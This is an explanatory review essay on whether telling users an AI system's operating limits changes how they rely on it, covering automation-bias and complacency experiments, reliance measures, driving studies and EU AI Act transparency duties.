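# Whether Telling Users an AI System's Operating Limits Changes How They Rely on It

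## What over-reliance is and what counts as an operating limit

Makers of AI systems routinely tell users what a system cannot do, will not do or tends to get wrong. This information may appear in small print under a chat window, in a manual, or in the system's own answer. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, dealt with such notices in cockpits and control rooms long before chat assistants existed. They asked whether users who have read about a system's limits check its output more, reject wrong advice and still accept correct advice, and that question applies almost unchanged to AI systems.

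A tenant asks a chat assistant whether her lease allows her to sublet. The assistant answers yes, but adds that it may lack context and that she should check the answer. She then asks how much notice she owes the landlord, and it answers thirty days. She can accept the answer, check the lease, or reject the answer. The earlier caution gives her a reason to check, but she can't learn from it whether notice periods are among the things the assistant gets wrong. She over-relies on the assistant if she accepts thirty days when the lease requires sixty, and under-relies on it if she rejects the answer when it is correct.

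An operating limit is a condition under which a system fails, a task it cannot do, or something its makers have set it not to do. For example, an assistant has an operating limit if it never received the last page of a lease it is asked about. A statement of limits is any text or signal, from any source, that informs a user of an operating limit.

### Trust, reliance and error

Reliance is behaviour, and trust is an attitude that can lead to it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It places trust in a chain taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if time, workload and effort permit. A statement of limits acts on beliefs,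 the first step in this chain. The tenant may believe the caution and still not check the lease, because it is forty pages long and she is short of time.

Trust and reliance can also differ in other ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that a person may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway, or may trust it highly because it happens to agree with them. A fall in reported trust after a warning is therefore weak evidence about what users then did. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats over-reliance on language models as a behaviour rather than an attitude.

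In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation from disuse, and these are now the standard terms. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, which Parasuraman and Riley commonly traced to false alarms. They used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a job without considering the effects on the people still doing it. As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit, which is disuse. Lee and See say misuse happens when people unknowingly violate the assumptions on which the automation depends. Statements of limits are one attempt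 to make those assumptions known, but a statement that reduces misuse may also cause disuse.

Ideally, a user's trust matches the system's capability. Lee and See call this match calibration, and they call trust above the system's capability overtrust and trust below it distrust. Two other properties of trust matter at least as much for statements of limits. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability; when it is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole and its long-run average. A tenant who trusts the assistant at 80 percent, when it is right 80 percent of the time, is well calibrated on average. But if she trusts it equally on rent arithmetic, where it is nearly always right, and on local housing law, where it often fails, she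 trusts it too little on the first and too much on the second.

The terms for these errors come from research on cockpits. *Automation bias*, a study of airline-style flight decks by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, used that term for errors people make when they let automated cues replace watching and checking. The errors come in two forms, and both were possible in the simulated flights that Skitka set up for *Automation*, a report for NASA. In these flights, an automated aid monitored the gauges and sent messages to the person flying. The person made an omission error if they missed a problem because the aid did not report it, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. They made a commission error if they took an action that the aid called for but the gauges contradicted.

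Both errors also occur outside the cockpit. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had made up. Relying on those citations was a commission error. The lawyers would have made an omission error if they had asked a model to list the weak points in their brief and overlooked one because it wasn't on the list.

Complacency is the habit behind many such errors. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, describe it as insufficient monitoring or cross-checking of an automated system, and regard it as a possible cause of both omission and commission errors. It is harder to observe than error because it leads to no error while the aid is right. They therefore work out which readings an operator would need to confirm a given diagnosis, then record the share of those readings the operator opened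 before acting. The score ranges from zero for no verification to one for full verification. It does not depend on whether the aid was right, and it measures something that error counts miss, because a person can look at all the evidence and still follow bad advice.

### How researchers measure reliance

Two proportions do most of the work:

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

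under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Suppose the assistant gives the tenant 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and she accepts 76 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. Her over-reliance is 60 percent, the share of wrong answers she accepts, and her under-reliance is 5 percent, the share of right answers she rejects. Appropriate reliance would bring both to zero. The gap between her acceptance rates for right answers (95 percent) and wrong answers (60 percent) is a simple measure of discrimination, meaning how well she tells right answers from wrong ones. Her overall acceptance rate, 88 percent, is a separate quantity, and a warning can lower it without improving her discrimination.

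A study therefore needs both proportions. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. Several reported how often users agreed with the system or switched to its answer, but these figures do not show whether the system was right in those cases.

Even with both proportions in hand, acceptance is ambiguous. If the tenant already believed that she owed thirty days before she asked, her acceptance of "thirty days" could mean that she followed the assistant or that she followed herself. Researchers deal with this by a two-stage design, which 20 of the 22 experiments used. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. Only cases in which the first answer differs from the advice then carry information about reliance, because only there does the final answer reveal which of the two the participant chose.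 *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four outcomes:

| First answer and advice | User keeps the first answer | User switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| User right, advice wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| User wrong, advice right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Relative self-reliance is the share of first-row cases in which the user keeps their original answer, and relative AI reliance is the share of second-row cases in which the user switches to the AI's. One minus relative self-reliance gives over-reliance, and one minus relative AI reliance gives under-reliance, both counted only where the user and the AI disagree.

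Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, accept the restriction to disagreements but think that the usual definition runs two failures together. They define the level of reliance as a conditional probability:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ user's first answer)

They then compare a user's γ with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same evidence and weighs it perfectly. By their definition, a user over-relies if her γ is above the ideal and under-relies if it is below.

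In an invented example, a user and an assistant disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The assistant is right on 70 and the user on 30. The ideal decision-maker would side with the assistant 75 times and get 85 questions right. The user sides with the assistant 60 times and gets 66 right, 48 by switching to its answer and 18 by keeping her own. By the usual measure, she accepted 12 of the assistant's 30 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 40 percent, and a designer might respond by strengthening the warning. By Guo and colleagues' measure, she under-relies because she sides with the assistant 60 times rather than 75, and a warning that made her switch even less often would move her further from the ideal.

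Guo and colleagues also divide the 19 questions that she loses against the ideal. Suppose the ideal decision-maker, limited to 60 switches, would get 80 right. Five of the lost questions are then reliance loss, which comes from switching too seldom, and the other 14 are discrimination loss, which comes from switching on the wrong questions. The paper expresses both losses as fractions of what an ideal decision-maker gains over following the better party every time, here 85 − 70 = 15. This user's main difficulty is telling which questions to switch on. The case-by-case proportions are more common and easier to compute, but they cannot separate these two losses.

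The two-stage design suits some uses of AI better than others. It requires answers that are clearly right or wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. It also requires participants to give their own answer before they see the advice, whereas someone who asks an assistant to summarise a lease often has no summary of their own.

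### Kinds of statements of limits

Statements of limits differ in what they leave the user to work out. The invented examples below all concern the tenant's assistant.

| Content | Example | What remains for the user |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "This assistant can make mistakes. Check important answers." | Which answers are mistaken |
| Task boundary | "The assistant cannot read handwritten amendments." | Whether the lease has any |
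| Behaviour description | "On scanned leases, the assistant misreads about one date in ten." | Whether this date is one of them |
| Rule the system must follow | "The assistant does not draft eviction notices." | Whether a related request falls under the rule |
| Live confidence signal | "62 percent likely to be correct", beside the thirty-day answer | Whether the figure is sound, and what to do at 62 percent |

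Experiments have long used general disclaimers. Bahner and colleagues told their trainee operators that the diagnostic aid might fail and warned them to cross-check it. Skitka's participants were told that their monitoring aid was not completely reliable and could give faulty information or miss events. Unlike the usual disclaimer, Skitka's instructions added that every other instrument was always accurate, so participants knew where to check the aid's output, though not when it would fail. A tenant who reads only "check important answers" may not know where to check them.

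The content of a statement affects which belief it can correct. Guo and colleagues distinguish a user's belief about how often an AI is right in general from the belief, after seeing a particular case, that it is right this time. An accuracy figure from testing can correct the general belief, and a disclaimer shifts it at least slightly. A behaviour description or a confidence signal comes closer to addressing the particular case. In Lee and See's terms, it offers specificity, while a disclaimer can at best improve calibration. Rules differ from all of these because they concern what the makers intended and need not involve any weakness; for example, an assistant that will not draft an eviction notice may be able to write one.

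Statements also differ by author. An engineer-written statement comes from the people who built or tested the system and is based on test results or design knowledge. The one-in-ten figure for dates would be an example if engineers had run the assistant on several hundred scanned leases and put the result in the manual. A model-generated statement is text that the system writes during use, such as "I can see only the first six pages of this lease." Both kinds can have the same content. A confidence figure may come from the engineers' records of past accuracy on similar questions, or the model may simply write a number. The caution in the tenant's chat could also have either origin. The model may have written it for her question, or engineers may have written it once and set the system to attach it to every answer. She cannot tell which from the screen, but the caution could carry information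 about her lease only if the model wrote it for her question.

Researchers disagree about how telling users a system's limits affects their reliance on it. Some argue that it helps, because users who know where a system fails can check its output there and accept it elsewhere. Others argue that it is not enough, because workload, habit and a long run of right answers influence users more than a stated limit does, and automation bias has proved resistant to training and instructions. A third possibility is that explaining limits can increase reliance, even on wrong outputs, because a frank account of the weak points makes the whole system look more dependable.

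## The case that stating limits helps people rely well

People who use a system for a while form a picture of how it behaves, including when it tends to fail, which researchers call a mental model. They use it to decide whether to accept each output. If their mental model is wrong or too simple, they will accept bad outputs where they don't know the system fails, and they may reject good ones after a failure they can't explain. A correct statement of limits should improve their mental model sooner than trial and error would.

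Seppelt and Lee (2006) made this argument for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and a set distance behind the vehicle in front. They wrote that drivers need to understand its braking and sensor limits because they have to intervene when a situation exceeds them. Ibrahim and colleagues apply similar reasoning to language models. They say even skilled professionals accept plausible wrong answers, especially when they are short of time or have been taught little about where these systems err. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of how people delegate question answering to AI, cites work from 2019 in which teams did better once people understood an AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI got no more accurate. It also cites a review that found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance. This finding matters because advocates of stating limits expect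 it to reduce both.

Makers often can't repair a known failure in an AI system, for reasons Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) give in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. A model learned from data has no single faulty line of code to correct, developers report that fixing one problem causes others, and the extra training data may be expensive or hard to find. Descriptions of the failure let people work with the imperfect model in the meantime, and revised descriptions can show them what has changed in a new version.

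### Behaviour descriptions in three tasks

Cabrera and colleagues wrote their behaviour descriptions to follow three principles from earlier research. A description should be actionable, helping the user decide whether to override the AI and what answer to use instead. It should be simple, because people work better with an AI whose errors are easy to define, and because in one earlier study extra detail about a model made people worse at spotting its mistakes. It should also be significant, covering only common or serious failures, because people who see constant alerts begin to ignore them. The researchers did not test these descriptions against ones written in another way.

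Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and later dropped 16 who failed an attention check or scored below 10 percent. Each person did one of three tasks: telling real hotel reviews from fake ones, sorting satellite images into ten classes, or identifying ten species of bird. Within each task, one group of 25 worked alone, a second saw an AI's answer to every item, and a third saw those answers with descriptions of the AI's behaviour.

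The AI was a mock-up whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance. They told participants that it was 90 percent accurate. Each participant labelled 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 items, but the other ten came from two types of case that it handled badly. It got two out of five right on one type and one out of five on the other, so its real accuracy was 22 out of 30, or 73 percent. In the review task, the weak cases were reviews of under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the image tasks, they were pairs of classes that look alike, such as clouds and glaciers, or red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers. Descriptions appeared only beside the ten weak-case items, and gave either the AI's accuracy on that type of item or the share of cases in which it confused the two classes.

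| Task | All 30 items | Ten described items | Twenty other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 56 percent without AI; 6 to 22 points higher with AI and descriptions | No significant difference | Both AI groups beat the group without AI |
| Satellite images | About 90 percent without AI; no significant difference | No significant difference | Both AI groups beat the group without AI |
| Birds | 0 to 16 points higher with AI and descriptions than without AI | Woodpeckers: the group with AI alone did worst. Wrens: no significant difference | Both AI groups beat the group without AI |

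The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. The bird task was the only one in which people with the AI and its descriptions did better than both the AI alone and people alone.

Cabrera and colleagues attribute the gains to two mechanisms. The first is the correction they had hoped for, which was clear with the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart on their own, but many followed the AI into error when they saw its answer without a description. With the description, they again did about as well as people without an AI. The second mechanism surprised the researchers. People who saw descriptions of the weak cases tended to rely on the AI more for items that had no description. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that an AI seems more dependable once its common errors fall into well-defined groups. The extra reliance helped here because the AI was right on 95 percent of the undescribed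 items. It would have been over-reliance if the AI had had further weak spots that nobody had described.

The overall figures are weaker support than they look. Both significant gains are for people who had the AI and the descriptions, relative to people who had neither. The group with descriptions did not differ significantly in overall accuracy from the group with the AI alone in any task, so the AI's answers may account for much of the improvement. On the 20 undescribed items, the group with descriptions tended to rely on the AI more on average, but the two AI groups did not differ significantly. With 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few points. Only the woodpecker result isolates the effect of a description on accuracy.

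The satellite task failed to show a benefit because people already scored about 90 percent on their own and caught the AI's errors without help. The review task is more instructive. It had only two possible answers, so if the AI is right on 20 percent of one kind of review, the opposite answer is right on 80 percent. A participant who reversed the AI on all ten described reviews and accepted it on the other 20 would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87 percent. But the group with descriptions scored below the AI's own 73 percent. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions were not actionable enough, because participants who knew the AI was probably wrong still did not know whether to override it. They list descriptions that suggest an alternative answer among the variations still to be tried.

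Descriptions did not significantly change how participants rated the AI's helpfulness, their trust in it or their likelihood of using it again, even in the task where descriptions changed what people did. They did seem to help people learn. In the review task, people with descriptions began at about the same accuracy as people with the AI alone, then improved by roughly 0.6 percentage points with each item, or about 18 points over the session.

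### Drivers who knew the limits in advance

Cabrera's participants worked for about fifteen minutes, which is too short to show how useful a stated limit is after weeks of use. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, followed 51 drivers over six weeks. The drivers covered the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times with an identical cruise control system, but they had read different descriptions of it. One group of 17 read a correct description that included all the failures that would occur. Another read an idealised description that left the failures out, and the remaining group read a description with added problems that never occurred.

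Trust grew steadily among the correctly informed drivers, although they encountered the same failures as the others. Drivers given the idealised description lost trust as the undescribed failures appeared, and did not regain it. Drivers who had read about non-existent problems started with less trust, but their trust rose over the three drives much as the correctly informed group's did. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, concludes from this that failures need not damage trust if drivers know about them beforehand, and that makers gain only a brief advantage by concealing them.

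The thesis also reports a behavioural measure, which matters because rising trust doesn't show that anyone drove more safely. During each drive, participants could work on a visual search task, and the researchers recorded how often they did, assuming that a driver who expects trouble will watch the road instead. Correctly informed drivers cut back on the task when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had experienced the failure once. That first failure is harmless in a simulator, but on a real motorway it could cause a crash, which stating the limits is meant to prevent.

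In another driving study, *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that drivers' mental models of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it had no effect. This also suggests that knowledge matters more than attitude when a system fails, so stating limits can be worthwhile even when it leaves trust ratings unchanged, as the descriptions did in Cabrera's experiment.

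The driving research also exposes a weakness in the position, because drivers gradually forgot limits they never ran into. The group that had read about non-existent problems was already less watchful for them on the second drive, which was reasonable because the problems weren't real. But the thesis found the same fading in an on-road study, in which fifteen drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times within two months. Their trust rose quickly and stayed level after the fifth drive (about 185 kilometres in all), while real limits that had not come up tended to drop out of their mental models. A driver cannot tell a false warning from a true one that has not yet applied. The thesis recommends that cars remind drivers of the limits from time to time.

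### Law and design guidance

Legislators have adopted much of this reasoning. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes special duties on high-risk systems, which include AI for screening job applicants and AI in medical devices. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, known circumstances that may reduce that accuracy, and, where appropriate, its performance on particular groups of people. The last item is effectively a behaviour description. Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.

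Neither article applies yet, so there are no results from the rules themselves. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

Designers have had similar advice for longer. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), most of them at Microsoft, published eighteen *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, the first two of which are to make clear what a system can do and how well it can do it. They drew the list from more than 150 existing recommendations, then asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples and violations of the guidelines in 20 products. The study shows that practitioners can understand the guidelines and recognise them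 in real products, but it didn't measure whether users accept fewer wrong outputs when a product follows them.

The Act's articles cite no experiments either, so their empirical support has to come from studies such as those by Cabrera and colleagues and by Beggiato and Krems, which apply only in part. Article 13 instructions go to the organisation that deploys the system, and the employee who sees the output may never open them. Cabrera's participants saw a one-line description beside the item it concerned, and Beggiato's drivers read about a single device with a handful of limits. Article 14 is closer to these conditions because it concerns what the overseer understands. However, it also requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and neither experiment tested a warning about the user's own tendencies.

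### Few, stable and correctable failures

Critics can accept these results and still object that they depend on favourable conditions. Cruise control has a short list of limits, the limits stay the same between drives, and a driver who notices one can brake. A general-purpose language model may meet none of these conditions.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tested the same kind of teaching on an easier and a harder task. Their algorithm searched for groups of items on which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model described each group in plain words, and participants studied the descriptions in a short training session (onboarding) before starting work. In one task, they looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with help from an image-recognition model. People alone scored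 78.5 percent, the model alone 79.0 percent, and people with the model but no onboarding 77.2 percent. With onboarding, accuracy rose to 82.6 percent. As in Cabrera's study, people who had learned where the AI fails used it more, choosing its answer on 25.5 percent of images, up from 16.5 percent.

Everyone in the study, onboarded or not, first saw a card with information about the AI, which complicates the comparison. For the traffic-light model, the card included its accuracy by category, such as 62 percent on images with one to four traffic lights and 90 percent on images with more than five. The people without onboarding had therefore already received a kind of behaviour description, and they did no better than people without the AI. Mozannar and colleagues had no group without the card, so its own effect is unknown. But the gain came from the onboarding, so their study is better evidence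 for teaching limits than for listing them. Opponents of the position put heavy emphasis on whether people also need to encounter real failures in training.

The harder task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test spanning 57 academic subjects, with answers from the language model GPT-3.5. People alone scored 52.8 percent and the model alone scored 72.9 percent. People with the model scored 75.0 percent without onboarding and 74.4 percent with it, so onboarding did not help. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the gap between people and the model was too wide, and that the model's one-sentence explanations often contained signs of doubt, so people already had some warning without onboarding.

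Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) revisited that failure in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They reused Mozannar's questions and taught descriptions, but asked participants whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions rather than scoring answers. They then compared these choices with whether the model answered each question correctly. After teaching, 18 of the 20 participants predicted the model's success or failure better, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations).

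This partly restores the case for stating limits, because descriptions can teach people when a language model is likely to fail, even if their answers get no better. But everyone saw the same questions twice, and there was no untaught group for comparison, so some of the gain may come from practice. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language processing and their friends after a pilot with paid online workers, in which they trusted only two of six participants to have understood the task, even after rewriting the instructions. The model was still GPT-3.5, which was long out of date by 2025.

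The results by subject also show that teaching can make people's predictions worse. Participants' accuracy at predicting the model's failures rose from 60 to 92 percent on elementary mathematics but fell from 64 to 12 percent on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions that did not clearly fit. Someone who reads a list of limits in a manual must also work out which ones apply, whereas the experimenters did this for Cabrera's participants by matching each description to its items.

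Stringham and colleagues also give a way to ask whether a model's failures are few enough to teach. For any group of similar questions they calculate two quantities:

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

A group of problems is worth teaching users about if its coverage and error ratio are both high. If coverage is low, the warning covers few errors, and if the error ratio is low, it mostly turns people away from good answers. In a test on 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by skill, the threshold was an error ratio of 0.5, which is one wrong answer in three. GPT-3.5 had five groups above the threshold, which together held 37.6 percent of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, with 11.2 percent. A user who learned that one limit perfectly would still have no warning for almost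 nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and sorting the problems more finely might reveal more groups. But a model could improve in a way that leaves its remaining errors too scattered to describe.

Limits also differ between models. On the same mathematics problems, three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 had four, seven and seven groups above the bar. A list written for one model may mislead users of another, including its successor. Cabrera and colleagues want makers to reissue the descriptions with each update, which seems right, but users would then have to unlearn the old list as well as learn the new one. A live confidence display would save them from memorising a list, and a model that could describe its own limits might keep the list current, if either proved accurate enough.

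That leaves correction. Suppose that a described kind of case makes up a share *s* of the work, that the AI is right on a proportion *a* of these cases, and that the user working alone is right on a proportion *h*. If she overrides the AI on all of them, her overall accuracy changes by

*s* × (*h* − *a*)

In Cabrera's bird task, woodpeckers were one-sixth of the items, and the AI was right on 20 percent of them. A participant who could identify 80 percent of the woodpeckers unaided could gain ten points overall by ignoring the AI on them, while one who could identify only 20 percent would gain nothing. The MMLU participants scored about 20 points below the model on average, so a warning could help them only on subjects where the model was weaker than they were. Stringham and colleagues point out that a user may knowingly defer to a doubtful answer because she has no better one, and they leave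 open how to guide her. A tenant who learns that her assistant misreads dates on scanned leases can check the page herself, but if she learns that it is unreliable on local housing law, she needs a lawyer or at least another source.

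## The case that being told is not enough

A user can correct a system's error only if she notices it. The tenant can check a date against the scanned page, but knowing that her assistant misreads dates won't help if, after forty questions, she has stopped opening the page. Researchers who study pilots and control-room operators have often seen such lapses, and some doubt that warnings do much to prevent them. They think people who know that an aid can fail still neglect to check it until they have seen it fail.

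### Students and pilots who knew the aid could fail

Much of this view goes back to an experiment that Skitka published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button each time the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half had only these instruments, while the others also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

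The students who used the aid were warned that it could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right, but they still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of these events, or 3 percent. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65 percent, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and only one followed none.

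The students are unlikely to have forgotten the warning. In a questionnaire after the flights, all of them remembered that the other instruments were accurate, and 37 of 40 remembered that the aid was not fully reliable. On average, they estimated that the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Failures they noticed during the flights may have added to their doubt. Students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of those instructions (a correlation of −0.44). But following wrong instructions correlated more strongly (0.66) with feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map.

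Ignoring the aid would have been a poor remedy, because students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, while students without it responded correctly to about 84.

Professional experience does not seem to protect pilots from automation bias either. Skitka notes that the bias also persisted among pilots who flew in two-person crews in a parallel simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. Pilots made more correct decisions when an automated aid gave correct advice. When the advice was wrong, they did worse than with no aid at all, although they could feel from the aircraft's motion that it was wrong. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only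 identified where the ice was.

### Telling people to check

If a general warning has so little effect, a firmer one might have more. Skitka tested this in a second experiment with 144 students, who flew the same kind of simulation alone or in pairs. Everyone heard that the aid could make mistakes and that the other instruments were accurate. Each student then received one of three versions of the instructions about checking.

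| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's directives against the instruments | 3.84 |
| You must check every directive | 3.31 |
| You must check every directive, and people tend to make two kinds of error with such aids | 2.59 |

Ordering people to check made no significant difference compared with telling them they could. Showing half the crews the word "Verify" beside every directive also made no difference. Adding a second crew member to share responsibility for monitoring did not reduce errors of either kind.

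The third version did work. It explained omission and commission errors, said that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and described how to avoid this. Students who received it followed 43 percent of the wrong directives, compared with 64 percent under the mildest instructions. This is evidence against the view that telling people achieves nothing. It also bears on Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the same tendency these students learned about.

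None of the instructions reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same split in their journal article on students working alone and in pairs, where teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A likely reason is that a wrong directive can remind the user of the advice to check, but when the aid misses an event, the user has to keep looking without any prompt on the screen.

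### Meeting a failure in training

Bahner and colleagues compared a warning with a warning plus experience. Twenty-four engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, though the researchers later excluded one for not following the procedure. The system normally kept oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within range automatically. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, an automated aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and listed the steps for managing the fault, which the student then carried out.

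Students could verify everything the aid told them, but each check took some effort. A tank level or flow rate appeared only when they clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds. They also had to record one reading every minute and click on a connection symbol that appeared unpredictably, about once a minute.

On the first day, the students practised finding and managing faults without the aid. On the second day, they practised with the aid on ten faults, after hearing that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid caught all ten faults for one group but missed two for the other. An experimenter gave the second group feedback on their fault detection after every 20 minutes of practice so that nobody overlooked the misses. The test that followed lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, misdiagnosed the fourteenth, and handled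 the rest correctly.

In the two minutes before a fault, while the aid was silent, students who had experienced missed alarms in training opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the group that had only been warned. At the tenth fault, 80 percent of the warned-only group did not notice the problem before it became extremely serious, compared with 18.2 percent of the experienced group. These percentages fit eight people out of ten and two out of eleven, so one person shifts them by about ten points, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. At the thirteenth fault, the figures were 22.2 and 18.2 percent, because one real miss during the test had brought the warned-only group almost level with the students who had experienced two in training.

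At the end, 74 percent of the students accepted the false diagnosis, with almost equal proportions in the two groups. Experiencing missed alarms had made students watch more closely for missed alarms but had not made them check diagnoses more thoroughly. During the first nine faults, both groups had opened about 60 percent of the readings they needed to confirm the aid's diagnoses. Students who later rejected the false diagnosis had opened 89 percent of those readings, compared with 49 percent for those who accepted it.

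An earlier experiment by the same Berlin group used false diagnoses in training instead of missed alarms. According to Bahner and colleagues' summary, students who had encountered false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that failures might occur, but they did not check more while the aid was silent. In that study, 21 percent of participants followed a false diagnosis in the test, compared with 74 percent in the later experiment, though differences other than the training may have contributed to the gap.

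A larger experiment supports the main finding. In *Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students on a newer version of the simulation. The researchers told every student that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should always cross-check its diagnosis before confirming it. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was false. Every student then received five or twenty correct diagnoses, followed by a false one. Of the 44 students who had never encountered a failure before, nine (20.4 percent) accepted this false diagnosis, compared with two (4.5 percent) of the 44 who had.

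Among the students who worked longest with the aid, trust ratings fell sharply after the early failure and then recovered slowly as the aid kept getting things right. These students did not check less as their trust returned. They opened 97.4 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 percent in the group without an early failure, and did not take significantly longer to decide.

### Competition for attention

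Attention may explain why one failure changes how people rely on automation when a warning does not. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experimental work and proposed an explanation of both problems based on attention. Complacency arises when people do several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias depends on similar processes, so people can fall into either even when they know that the aid is fallible. Experts are susceptible as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome complacency.

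Reichenbach and colleagues describe how inattention could build up. Each correct output raises the user's trust, and she puts a little less effort into the next check. Since the aid is usually right, she saves effort without harm, which encourages her to check even less. A failure reverses this process by showing her that skipping a check can have consequences. A warning read before the session may make her first few checks more careful, but it cannot ensure that she finds an error on the twentieth.

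The Berlin experiments give good support to only part of this account. They clearly show the effect of a failure, but not a gradual decline in checking. Checking did not fall measurably as correct diagnoses accumulated, either in the study by Bahner and colleagues or in the later one, and students who had seen twenty correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept a false one than students who had seen five. The sessions lasted two hours or less, so they could easily have missed a decline over weeks of ordinary work. But the warned students' main lapse in these studies was checking incompletely from the beginning, rather than stopping later.

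If failures do the teaching, a more reliable system teaches more slowly. For a system that is right on a proportion *r* of its outputs, with failures that occur independently of one another, the chance that a user meets no failure in *n* uses is

*r*ⁿ

When the system is right 90 percent of the time, only about one user in 200 sees no failure in 50 uses. At 99 percent, six users in ten see none. Improving a system from 90 to 99 percent therefore leaves many more people who know only from the warning that it can fail.

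Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", a sentence that supporters of the position often cite. The evidence supports it if "prevented" means eliminated, since even with Skitka's best instructions, students followed more than two out of six wrong directives. But training and instructions still have an effect. Those same instructions cut commission errors by about a third, and Manzey's own group had shown that failures staged in training make people check more.

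Some people check the aid's diagnosis and still follow it when it is wrong. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, about a fifth of the students who accepted the false diagnosis had opened every reading that disproved it. To investigate this, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had decided on the final diagnosis and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted the false diagnosis. Six had not opened all the relevant readings. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. Only one student understood the contradiction, and he could not clearly explain why he followed the aid anyway.

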